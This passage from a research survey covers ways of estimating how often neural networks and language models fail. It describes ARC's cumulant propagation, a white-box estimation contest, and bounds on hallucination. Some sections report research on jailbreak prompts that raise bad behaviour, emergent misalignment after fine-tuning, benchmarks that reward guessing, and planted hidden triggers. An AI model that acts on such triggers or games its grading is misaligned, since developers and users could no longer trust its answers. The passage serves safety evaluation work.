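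People may be unable to look for such gaps themselves, because an explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. ARC accepts this, since only an algorithm has to use the explanation, and so avoids assuming that dangerous structure takes a form people can understand. Evaluators could still test the estimator on failures common enough to count. But to trust it on much rarer failures, they would have to assume that it works equally well where nobody has checked, and ARC set out to avoid that kind of inductive step. Only a proof that the estimator is accurate on networks of that kind would remove the assumption.

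## What weight-based estimates have achieved

ARC's strongest results so far are for networks with random weights, where it can prove how accurate its estimates are on average. They come from cumulant propagation, a method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method summarises the distribution of a network's activations with a set of statistics, then uses the weights to calculate how those statistics change from layer to layer, without running the network on any input.

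### Carrying a distribution through the weights

ARC applies the method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest common type of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights, then applies an activation function to each result. ReLU, a popular activation function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

If the input is random, so are the activations, and cumulants describe their distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means $\mu_i$ and the second-order ones are the covariances. The third-order cumulant of three activations is

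$$\kappa_{ijk}=E\big[(X_i-\mu_i)(X_j-\mu_j)(X_k-\mu_k)\big].$$

When $i$, $j$ and $k$ are the same activation, this measures how lopsided its distribution is. A normal distribution's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so the higher cumulants measure how far the activations are from normally distributed.

Multiplying by a grid of weights $W$ changes the cumulants in a way that one can calculate exactly:

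$$\mu'=W\mu,\qquad \Sigma'=W\Sigma W^{\top},\qquad \kappa'_{abc}=\sum_{i,j,k}W_{ai}W_{bj}W_{ck}\,\kappa_{ijk},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the table of covariances. The activation function is harder. The method expands it as a series of Hermite polynomials, which suit the normal curve, and drops the later terms.

A tiny network shows why the higher cumulants matter. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent inputs from the standard normal distribution, and let

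$$S=\text{ReLU}(x_1)+\text{ReLU}(x_2).$$

Each ReLU output has a mean of 0.399, a variance of 0.341 and a third cumulant of 0.326. The two outputs are independent, so their cumulants add. $S$ therefore has a mean of 0.798, a variance of 0.682 (a standard deviation of 0.826) and a third cumulant of 0.653.

A failure now means $S>4$. The table gives estimates of the failure rate from a normal curve and from the Edgeworth series, a standard formula that corrects the normal curve using higher cumulants.

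| Cumulants used | Estimated chance that $S>4$ |
|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 0.005% |
| Mean, variance and third cumulant | 0.064% |
| Mean, variance, third and fourth cumulants | 0.26% |
| True value | 0.24% |

The normal curve's estimate is about 45 times too low. When both inputs are positive, $S$ is $x_1+x_2$, which has a standard deviation of 1.41, so 4 is only 2.8 standard deviations above its mean. But ReLU turns every negative input into zero, which shrinks the overall standard deviation, so the curve underestimates the probability of large values. It also assigns a 17% probability to negative values of $S$, which are impossible.

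Higher cumulants also capture dependence between activations that covariances miss. Suppose another neuron in the same layer computes $D=\text{ReLU}(x_1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)$. The covariance of $S$ and $D$ is zero, so a method that tracked only covariances would treat them as independent. The third-order cumulant of $S$, $D$ and $D$ is 0.653, because $D$ tends to vary more when $S$ is large.

Tracking every cumulant soon becomes impractical. A layer with 256 neurons has about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting duplicates. The method therefore tracks cumulants only up to a chosen order $K$.

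Stopping early causes a subtler error, which widening the network cannot remove. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is usually small, so the dropped terms hardly matter. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network widens, so the terms dropped there still matter. ARC's method corrects this by expanding the powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. For odd $K$, it also tracks one number that summarises the next order, such as the sum of the variances when $K=1$. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the networks became wider.

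### Faster than sampling on wide random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte, Winer and colleagues prove how this method compares with sampling. They consider an MLP of width $n$ whose weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$. Its inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the task is to estimate the average of each output with a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$. Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, and each run takes a number of operations proportional to $n^2$, so the total time is of order

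$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The basic version of cumulant propagation matches this. A version that stores the largest tables of cumulants in a compressed form takes time of order

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which is faster by a factor of $n$. For the faster version, $\varepsilon^2$ has to shrink at least as fast as $1/n^2$ as the network widens. At a width of 256, that roughly means asking for the accuracy of 65,000 samples or more.

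Both theorems also require polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers, and an $\varepsilon$ that shrinks no faster than some power of $1/n$. They hold up to constant factors that could be large, and they bound the average error over random choices of weights, not the error for any particular network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to ReLU, which is not a polynomial.

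The experiments used ReLU networks and measured computation by counting arithmetic operations. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the weight-based method were more accurate than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. By comparison, quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement to sampling that spreads the inputs evenly, helped by a factor of 1 to 10.

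The advantage was around 1,000 times with two hidden layers and usually 10 to 100 times with four. With eight, the method fell behind sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that with $L$ hidden layers the squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K,$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. On that formula, making a network deeper without making it wider quickly erodes the benefit of tracking more cumulants.

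The savings are also in arithmetic rather than running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously tried to optimise the code.

The rare-event experiment comes closest to estimating a failure rate. Its final activation function was replaced with one that returns 1 when a neuron's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing that threshold. With third-order cumulants, the method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. Its typical relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, which is 100 times lower than one in 5,695. Naive sampling would need over 6 million samples for that accuracy, about 1,100 times as many. The method continued to beat sampling and three other baselines until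 the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

Cumulant propagation derives the distribution of activations from the weights instead of fitting it to sampled activations, as activation extrapolation does. The result therefore doesn't depend on which inputs were sampled. Its errors come from the cumulants and terms it leaves out.

ARC ultimately wants to use such estimates to train models. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tried this by training an MLP of width 8 to imitate a random MLP of width 16, using the estimated error instead of the error on sampled inputs. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the estimates have good guarantees only for random networks, and the smaller network stopped being random as soon as it began to learn.

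### A contest that sampling methods led

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest in which ARC offered prizes for better methods. Entrants wrote a program that received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average activation of each neuron in its last layer. The program could use as much arithmetic as about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. Its score was the squared error, with a bonus for using less arithmetic than allowed.

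The Alignment Research Center strongly predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best algorithms would use no sampling, although the rules allowed it. The center's own algorithms had used none on wide, shallow networks. The organisers changed the network's dimensions between rounds of the challenge.

| Round | Width | Layers | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
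| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

In the warm-up, the leading entries appeared to combine ARC's third-order method with small trained networks that refined its estimates. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) then announced a round with networks four times as deep and $50,000 in prizes. This time the prediction failed, as the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

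The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower than those in Phase 1 to give cumulant methods a better chance. If the conjectured error formula is right, this change lowered the error bound for third-order cumulants by a factor of 512. Phase 2 had another $100,000 in prizes and a deadline of 17 October 2026, and a participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries, so the public Phase 1 scores were provisional.

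*A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey by a participant, gives more detail about why the cumulant methods struggled. In one team's measurements, the error of ARC's third-order method grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and then 11.8 as the depth doubled from 4 layers to 8, 16 and 32, and the method was unstable at 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. Another team found that a method tracking only means and variances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The survey covers only published methods, so it leaves out those of the highest-scoring entrants, who had published nothing.

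Many methods in the survey combined sampling with calculations from the weights. One team used a rough calculation to identify neurons that would almost always or almost never be active, and concentrated its samples on the rest. Another calculated the average of some activations partway through the network and compared it with the average in its sample. If the sample's average was too high, the team adjusted the final estimate to compensate, which improved its results by a factor of about 2.4.

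*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a Phase 2 entry, averaged two estimates, giving 75% of the weight to covariance propagation and 25% to sampling. When two estimates have unrelated errors, the errors partly cancel, so the average can be more accurate than either estimate. The entry reported a 25% improvement over its baseline on 100 public test networks.

In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers separate prizes for the methods that most improve its understanding, and says it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling. That is reasonable for a research programme, but the results of those prizes would not show whether sampling or weight-based estimation is more accurate.

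Phase 1 is good evidence that known forms of cumulant propagation are unreliable in narrow, deep networks. It is weaker evidence about failure rates, because the contest scored estimates of average activations, which sampling estimates well, whereas cumulant propagation had its greatest advantage in ARC's own experiments when estimating rare events. But nobody has shown that this advantage holds at 32 layers, and an estimator that gets the average wrong is unlikely to be reliable for rare events.

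### No guaranteed speedup

ARC had also hoped for a mathematical guarantee of doing better than sampling. The matching sampling principle, its conjecture that deduction can always keep up with sampling, would allow a tie. The stronger conjecture concerned cumulative squared error, which is infinite for sampling. The squared error of $n$ samples is proportional to $1/n$, and the sum

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\cdots$$

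grows without limit. A method with a finite total would have to improve slightly faster than sampling as its budget grew, by a logarithmic factor.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports estimators that achieve this for several problems. One estimates the share of settings that satisfy a random logical formula, and another estimates the covariance of the outputs of a chain of linear operations, even in the worst case. But the paper also reports a counterexample to the general conjecture. An internal OpenAI model found and proved the counterexample during a collaboration between the two organisations.

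The original principle still holds, since it requires only that weight-based estimates match sampling. But matching sampling is not enough for rare failures, and the counterexample shows that some computations don't allow even a logarithmic improvement over it. Any larger advantage on a trained model would have to come from structure in that model.

### Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

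Training adds such structure but also breaks the approximation that makes random networks manageable. The activations in a wide random network are close to normal, and the low-order cumulants capture most of the difference from a normal distribution. After training, a few particular higher-order cumulants can matter a lot, and the method would need a way to identify them. The Alignment Research Center suspects that some form of "advice" could supply this information, with an algorithm updating the advice at every training step. It compares analyzing random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating the advice to the inductive step, which is much harder.

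The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple tasks, shows that even tiny trained networks are hard to analyze. The task ARC has studied most is finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks for this task read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons.

The smallest of the three that ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it only has to find the smaller one. It chooses by comparing two outputs. Because the network uses ReLU and adds no constants, the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges around the origin, and within each wedge the difference between the outputs has the form

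$$\Delta=a_0x_0-a_1x_1,$$

with positive $a_0$ and $a_1$. A perfect network would change its answer exactly on the line $x_0=x_1$. This one changes it where $a_0x_0=a_1x_1$, and in the two wedges that contain the line, $a_0$ and $a_1$ differ by about one part in $2^{11}$. That tilts the boundary by about $1/2^{12}$ radians on each side of the origin. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the failure rate is the share of the full circle between the two lines:

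$$\frac{2\times 2^{-12}}{2\pi}=\frac{1}{2\pi\times2^{11}}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

The estimate is very close to the measured rate. Naive sampling would take about 1.3 million trials to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10%, while ARC needed only a few operations. So one can deduce a small failure rate from a trained network's weights, at least when someone can check every wedge. In a deeper network, the number of regions to check grows exponentially.

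ARC's next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries in the weights. This is the largest network in the collection that ARC believes it more or less understands.

The third network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. Some compute the largest number so far, and others compute the largest number with one position left out. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections that ARC couldn't interpret, and it had no good way to handle the errors from its approximations. ARC therefore has no estimate of the trained network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and would consider one a major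 breakthrough.

This network is wrong on 4.7% of inputs, which is often enough that about 2,000 trials would measure its failure rate with a relative standard error of 10%.

### Scoring an explanation

To say that it understands a network, ARC needs a test of when an explanation is complete. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes measuring how surprising the network's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. An outcome with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and

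$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The surprise of the explanation counts the coincidences that it relies on, which prevents someone from explaining anything by simply listing the answers.

ARC's example is a logic circuit with 8 inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. If each output were a coin flip, this result would carry 256 bits of surprise. Taking facts about the circuit into account reduces the total.

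| Facts in the explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The complete explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always true and the OR gate outputs "true". The pattern of NOT gates barely justifies the bits needed to describe it until someone also notices the pattern of AND and OR gates.

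ARC counts an explanation as complete when its total surprise is no more than the amount of optimisation, in bits, used to choose the network. Its explanation of the 10-parameter network has a total surprise of about 40 bits. More than half of those bits come from checking that $a_0$ and $a_1$ nearly agree in two wedges, an agreement that training probably had to produce. ARC thinks the amount of optimisation is plausibly about 40 bits too, but it has no exact figure.

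A good score would be reassuring because it would leave little room for unnoticed structure. But calculating the score requires knowing how the network behaves, which evaluators can measure for a common task but not for a catastrophe that happens once in a trillion prompts. ARC plans to find an explanation with low total surprise during training and then use it to check other properties. This still assumes that an explanation of what the network usually does also covers the rare failures.

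### Proofs that bound the rate

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on a simple algorithmic task and formally proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. Proving that accuracy is at least 99% also proves that the failure rate is at most 1%. Such a bound is certain to hold if the proof is correct and uses the right prompt class and judge, whereas an interval from a random sample can miss the true rate by chance.

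The longest proof checks every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but is impossible for a language model. The shortest proof uses only the fact that accuracy can't be below 0%. Useful proofs lie in between and use an understanding of the network to cover many inputs at once. Among these, shorter proofs generally give looser bounds.

According to the Alignment Research Center, which supported the work, the bounds are loose because a proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between parts of the network. For example, if 100 small interactions can each shift an output by up to 0.01 in either direction, a proof that uses no other information has to allow for a total shift of 1. If the shifts are independent and average zero, a typical total is at most 0.1. Proving that the shifts don't all go in the same direction may be impossible in practice, for the same reason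 that nobody can prove that the digits of pi behave like random digits.

ARC applied its own approach to the same transformer, approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. Discovering further structure in the transformer could show these estimates to be wrong, but it could not invalidate a correct proof. ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. A proven upper bound of 5% on the failure rate would be of little use to a developer trying to show that a failure happens less than once in a million prompts.

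### The distance to a language model

Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 8 billion parameters, roughly 250 million times as many as the largest AlgZoo network that ARC believes it understands. Cumulant propagation works on much larger networks, such as the 16.8-million-parameter ones in Phase 2 of the contest, but those networks were untrained, with random weights.

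Size may not be the main obstacle, because language models are typically far wider than they are deep, which suits cumulant propagation. But they are transformers, and the MLP results don't cover the part of each layer that computes how much attention to give to earlier tokens. Even for random MLPs, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list the limits of great depth and of very high accuracy at a fixed width as open problems.

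Another gap is that the distribution of prompts users send has no simple formula. A normal distribution does, so its cumulants are known exactly before the calculation starts. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues name inputs without such a formula as a key challenge. If the cumulants were calculated from a sample of prompts, the estimate would again depend on whether the sample represents the rest.

The rare event in ARC's experiment was also much simpler than a harmful reply, since it depended on whether one neuron passed a threshold after a single run. To deduce a language model's failure rate, an estimator would have to track the distribution of activations through hundreds of linked runs, one for each token, and then through the judge.

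ARC plans to record a model's structure as training creates it, but it has not published an estimator built this way that competes with sampling, even on the 432-parameter network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying conjecture is bold. It would imply that, given the training histories of two chess-playing networks, one could accurately estimate how often the first beats the second without having them play a game.

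## What architecture and training settle in advance

A model's architecture and training produce its weights and so help determine its failure rate. This does not mean that the rate can be calculated from the architecture and training alone, before anyone inspects the weights or runs the model. Claiming that it can is stronger than claiming that the rate can be deduced from the weights.

### Every reply is possible

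The last step of a language model is usually the softmax function, which turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax computes each token's probability from $e^z$, where $z$ is the token's logit. Since $e^z$ is above zero for every finite $z$, every token has some probability at every step, and so does every string of tokens. A model that samples from these probabilities could give any reply to any prompt, including every harmful one, so its failure rate is above zero on any prompt class where some reply would count as a failure. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply this argument to false statements and add that these will still be rare if their probability is small.

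The architecture allows that probability to be extremely small. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and every logit is within 30 of the highest. Each token then has a probability of at least $e^{-30}/100{,}000$, or about $9\times10^{-19}$, and each 100-token reply has a probability of at least $10^{-1803}$. Even if a tenth of the $10^{500}$ possible replies were harmful, their minimum probabilities would add up to about $10^{-1304}$.

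The architecture also allows a failure rate close to 100%. A model might start each reply with one of two tokens, one leading to a refusal and the other to a harmful answer. If the refusal token's logit is higher by $g$, the probability of a harmful answer is $1/(1+e^g)$. Models with the same architecture can therefore have failure rates of 0.7% ($g=5$), about one in 1.2 million ($g=14$) or 99.3% ($g=-5$).

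Common decoding settings can make some replies impossible. Top-$k$ sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step, and top-$p$ sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least $p$. Both set the probability of every other token to zero. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists a top-$p$ of 0.95 for the company's own model, and a top-$p$ of 0.8 with a top-$k$ of 20 for Qwen3-Coder. The weights determine whether such settings exclude every harmful reply.

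An architecture can impose a substantial minimum failure rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model must assign the same probabilities to their continuations. If it writes "his mind" with probability $q$, it is wrong at least $q$ of the time after the "she" prompt and at least $1-q$ of the time after the "he" prompt. When the two prompts are equally common, the failure rate is at least 50%, however the developer trained the model.

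Modern transformers use far more than two words as context, and their apparent limits can be misleading. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", but this doesn't make it impossible for the architecture to count letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly.

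### Facts that appear only once

Training gives a more informative lower bound on the failure rate. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text. The result is called a base model. Kalai and Vempala show that a base model that predicts well must make some factual errors, even if all of its training text was true.

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. New text will mention some birthdays that were not in the training data, so a good predictor has to reserve some probability for them. But it cannot tell which date is right for a person it has never read about, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Most of that reserved probability therefore produces false birthdays when the model generates text.

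Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much probability the model should reserve for facts it hasn't seen. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species so far, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of the facts in new text will be new to the model.

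With a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the share of false statements $H$ is

$$H\ge M-C-\frac{300F}{G}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and $M$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by $n$. $C$ measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities are from how often things occur in real text. $F$ is the number of possible true statements of this kind, and $G$ is the number of possible false ones.

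The proof assumes that the training documents are independent draws, that each contains at most one fact, and that all the facts are true. It also assumes that the training data gives no reason to think one unseen statement more likely than another. For 100 million documents, $M=20\%$ and a million falsehoods for every truth, a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements at least 19.9% of the time. For birthdays, though, $300F/G$ is $300/364$, or 82%, which makes the bound useless.

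### From classifying to generating

Kalai and colleagues later found a tighter bound by comparing generation with an easier task, telling valid statements from errors. Let $|V|$ and $|E|$ be the numbers of possible valid statements and errors. Use the base model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and test it on a mixture of half valid statements from the training distribution and half random errors. The classifier can make two kinds of mistake:

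1. It can accept an error. If it accepts a share $a$ of all errors, the model must generate those errors with a total probability of at least $a$, because each has a probability above $1/|E|$.
2. It can reject a valid statement. If the rejected valid statements make up a share $b$ of the training text, a calibrated model gives rejected statements a total probability of about $b$. At most $|V|/|E|$ of that can go to valid ones, so errors get the rest.

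The classifier's overall mistake rate is $c=(a+b)/2$, which gives

$$R\ge 2c-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the model's miscalibration at the threshold. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of the mixture, the model generates errors at least about 20% of the time. This holds for any architecture, but someone has to measure $c$ or show that the facts cannot be learned.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues do the latter. Their version includes prompts and allows the answer "I don't know". Let $S$ be the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples $N$, and let every question have $w$ possible wrong answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

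$$R\ge S-\frac{2}{w}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

For birthdays with $S=20\%$, a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples has a failure rate of at least 18.0%. With a million examples, this lower bound falls to 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated models come close to the bound, with a failure rate of at most 20.1% for 100 million examples, so no general lower bound for calibrated models could be much higher.

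### Why a lower bound is not an estimate

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no factual errors. The inequality still holds because the model is so badly calibrated that $\delta$ cancels the other terms. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that avoids them by answering questions from a fixed database, using a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise declining to answer.

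Developers also change the base model in post-training, which trains it to follow instructions and avoid harmful or false answers. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but less so afterwards. The bound for the base model may therefore not apply to the model people use.

Kalai and colleagues propose a reason that released models still make things up. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. A random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so training for high scores rewards guessing. If each wrong answer were penalized nine points, the same guess would lose about nine points on average. This may explain why errors persist after post-training, but it doesn't predict how often they occur.

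The true rate can also be far above the bound. Kalai and Vempala note that models invent references to books and articles, although their argument gives no reason to expect this, since such references usually appear many times in training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, considered treating the bound as an equation for the actual rate. The coefficients changed significantly with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they used the theory only for qualitative conclusions.

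*Innovation* (2026) points out that the original bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough, unless we assume that unseen facts are equally frequent on average.

The inequality with $c$ could in principle apply to harmful replies as well as false ones, but whether a reply is harmful is much less arbitrary than a person's birthday. If the model can separate harmful replies from harmless ones almost perfectly, both $c$ and the bound are close to zero.

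### Prompts that bring out a behaviour

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf and colleagues (2023) prove, within their Behavior Expectation Bounds framework, that if a model has any finite probability of showing a behaviour, some prompts can trigger it, and longer prompts can do so with a higher probability. They argue that reducing a bad behaviour is therefore not enough to make a model safe against attackers.

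A simple mixture shows how this can happen. Suppose a model writes like a well-behaved writer 999,999 times in a million and like a badly behaved one the rest of the time. An attacker writes a prompt in which the bad writer is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as the good one to produce each sentence. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of the bad writer by $e$, so its probability reaches 55% after 14 sentences and 99.8% after 20. If the bad writer were a million times rarer, at one in a trillion, the attacker would need only twice as many sentences, 28, to pass 50%.

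A softmax output alone does not establish the mixture, because it guarantees only that each bad reply has a nonzero probability. Those probabilities could come from scattered errors that no prompt makes much more likely. Even if a triggering prompt exists, it may almost never occur in the prompt class. The result therefore applies to the worst prompt an attacker could write, and the failure rate could still be any size.

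*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a different kind of limit, the highest average reward that alignment can reach without moving a model more than a given distance from the original. The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. As an example, let a harmless reply earn a reward of 1 and a failure earn 0. If the original model fails on a prompt with probability $r$ and the new one with probability $p$, a distance of $K$ allows only values of $p$ that satisfy

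$$p\ln\frac{p}{r}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}\le K.$$

With $r=20\%$ and $K=0.1$, the new risk is at least 4.6%. Removing the failures completely requires $K=0.22$. But if $r$ is one in a million, removing them requires a $K$ of only about one in a million, so this limit does not prevent us from eliminating rare failures.

### One recipe, different rates

If the recipe for a model determined its failure rate, training the model again would give the same rate. Researchers can test this by changing only the training seed, which sets random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The sampling seed is different because it affects replies but not weights. Refusals in *The Instability of Safety* (2025) vary because of sampling seeds and temperature, so $R$ already includes that variation.

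D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. Changing arbitrary choices such as the random seed left performance on ordinary tests the same but altered performance on stress tests, which measure a model's behavior in less usual conditions. The usual training process therefore didn't determine which of many models, equally accurate on ordinary tests, would result.

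*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal et al., 2025) provides some contrary evidence. It compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. But these were base models, and average performance can be stable even when rarer behaviour differs greatly between seeds.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, produces visible differences in harmful behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama and a Mistral model on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination, but by different amounts. A Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. This was the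 largest gap among many comparisons, and some of it may be due to chance in the replies, which could give each figure a standard error of up to two percentage points.

The largest test so far is by Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset, and gave each the same safety training twice, with different seeds. They drew 20 replies from each of the 150 resulting models to 3,212 harmful requests written as jailbreaks, and counted a reply as a failure unless a judge labeled it a refusal.

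About 49% of the variation in failure rates between models came from the dataset, 32% from the pretraining run and 19% from the seed used in post-training. These shares are uncertain, with an interval of 12% to 70% for the dataset's share. A single model's rate typically differed from the average for its dataset by 3.4 percentage points. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they ranked the datasets in the opposite order to the six-model averages 23% of the time.

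Chance in training had an even larger effect on which prompts caused failures. Failure rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.98 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.81 between two runs on the same data, and 0.78 between runs on different data. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the original seed, data and starting weights. The resulting models' failure rates correlated at only 0.84 with the original's and with each other's, because small differences in how graphics chips round numbers can build up during training. Even a complete training recipe, including the seed, may therefore not reproduce the same model.

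The judge missed many refusals, so the average failure rate was 53% by its labels but about 28% after a correction based on human checks. Human labels on four of the models still showed that models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely. The models were also small, and a spread of 3.4 points around a rate this high doesn't show how much a rate near one in a million would vary.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), reinforcement learning eventually raised the rate of misaligned behaviour close to the maximum, but the behaviour began at widely different points across seeds. A developer who knew the eventual rate still couldn't have predicted the rate partway through training.

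Testing one trained model more thoroughly doesn't reduce this uncertainty about the recipe. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) notes that error bars based on evaluation samples can understate the differences between training runs, so it repeats its comparisons with each run as one observation, though it had only four or five runs per condition. With five runs in each of two conditions, there are 252 ways to divide the results into two groups of five, so the smallest possible two-sided $p$-value in an exact permutation test is $2/252$, or about 0.008.

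### Predictions from other models

The training data can still reveal a lot about a model's behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in a narrow area, such as car maintenance, made it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Good advice in the same areas did not have this effect. Two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour can fail in entirely different ways, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores eight behaviours separately.

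Which prompts will draw misaligned replies after fine-tuning is partly predictable beforehand. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far the base model's internal representation of each test prompt was from the average representation of the fine-tuning data. Prompts closer to that average drew more "evil" replies after fine-tuning. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect ordering. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards. A rank correlation measures how well distance orders the prompts, not how risky each prompt is. Converting a distance into a risk would require measured results from models already fine-tuned.

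More ambitiously, an evaluator could measure the failure rates of many models by sampling, then train a second network to predict each model's rate from its weights. That network could estimate a new model's failure rate without running it. The method is inductive even though it uses the weights, because it relies on the new model resembling those in the training set. Unlike the explanations that ARC hopes to build during training, it involves no deduction about how the new model works.

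If failures are rare, building the training set would take a very large number of trials. Measuring one model's failure rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 100 million trials, so measuring 100 such models takes 10 billion. The training set may also miss rare kinds of model. If none of 150 independently trained models has a hidden trigger, then by the rule of three, up to 2% of models trained in the same way could still have one. A developer or attacker who plants a trigger may also produce a model unlike any of the 150.

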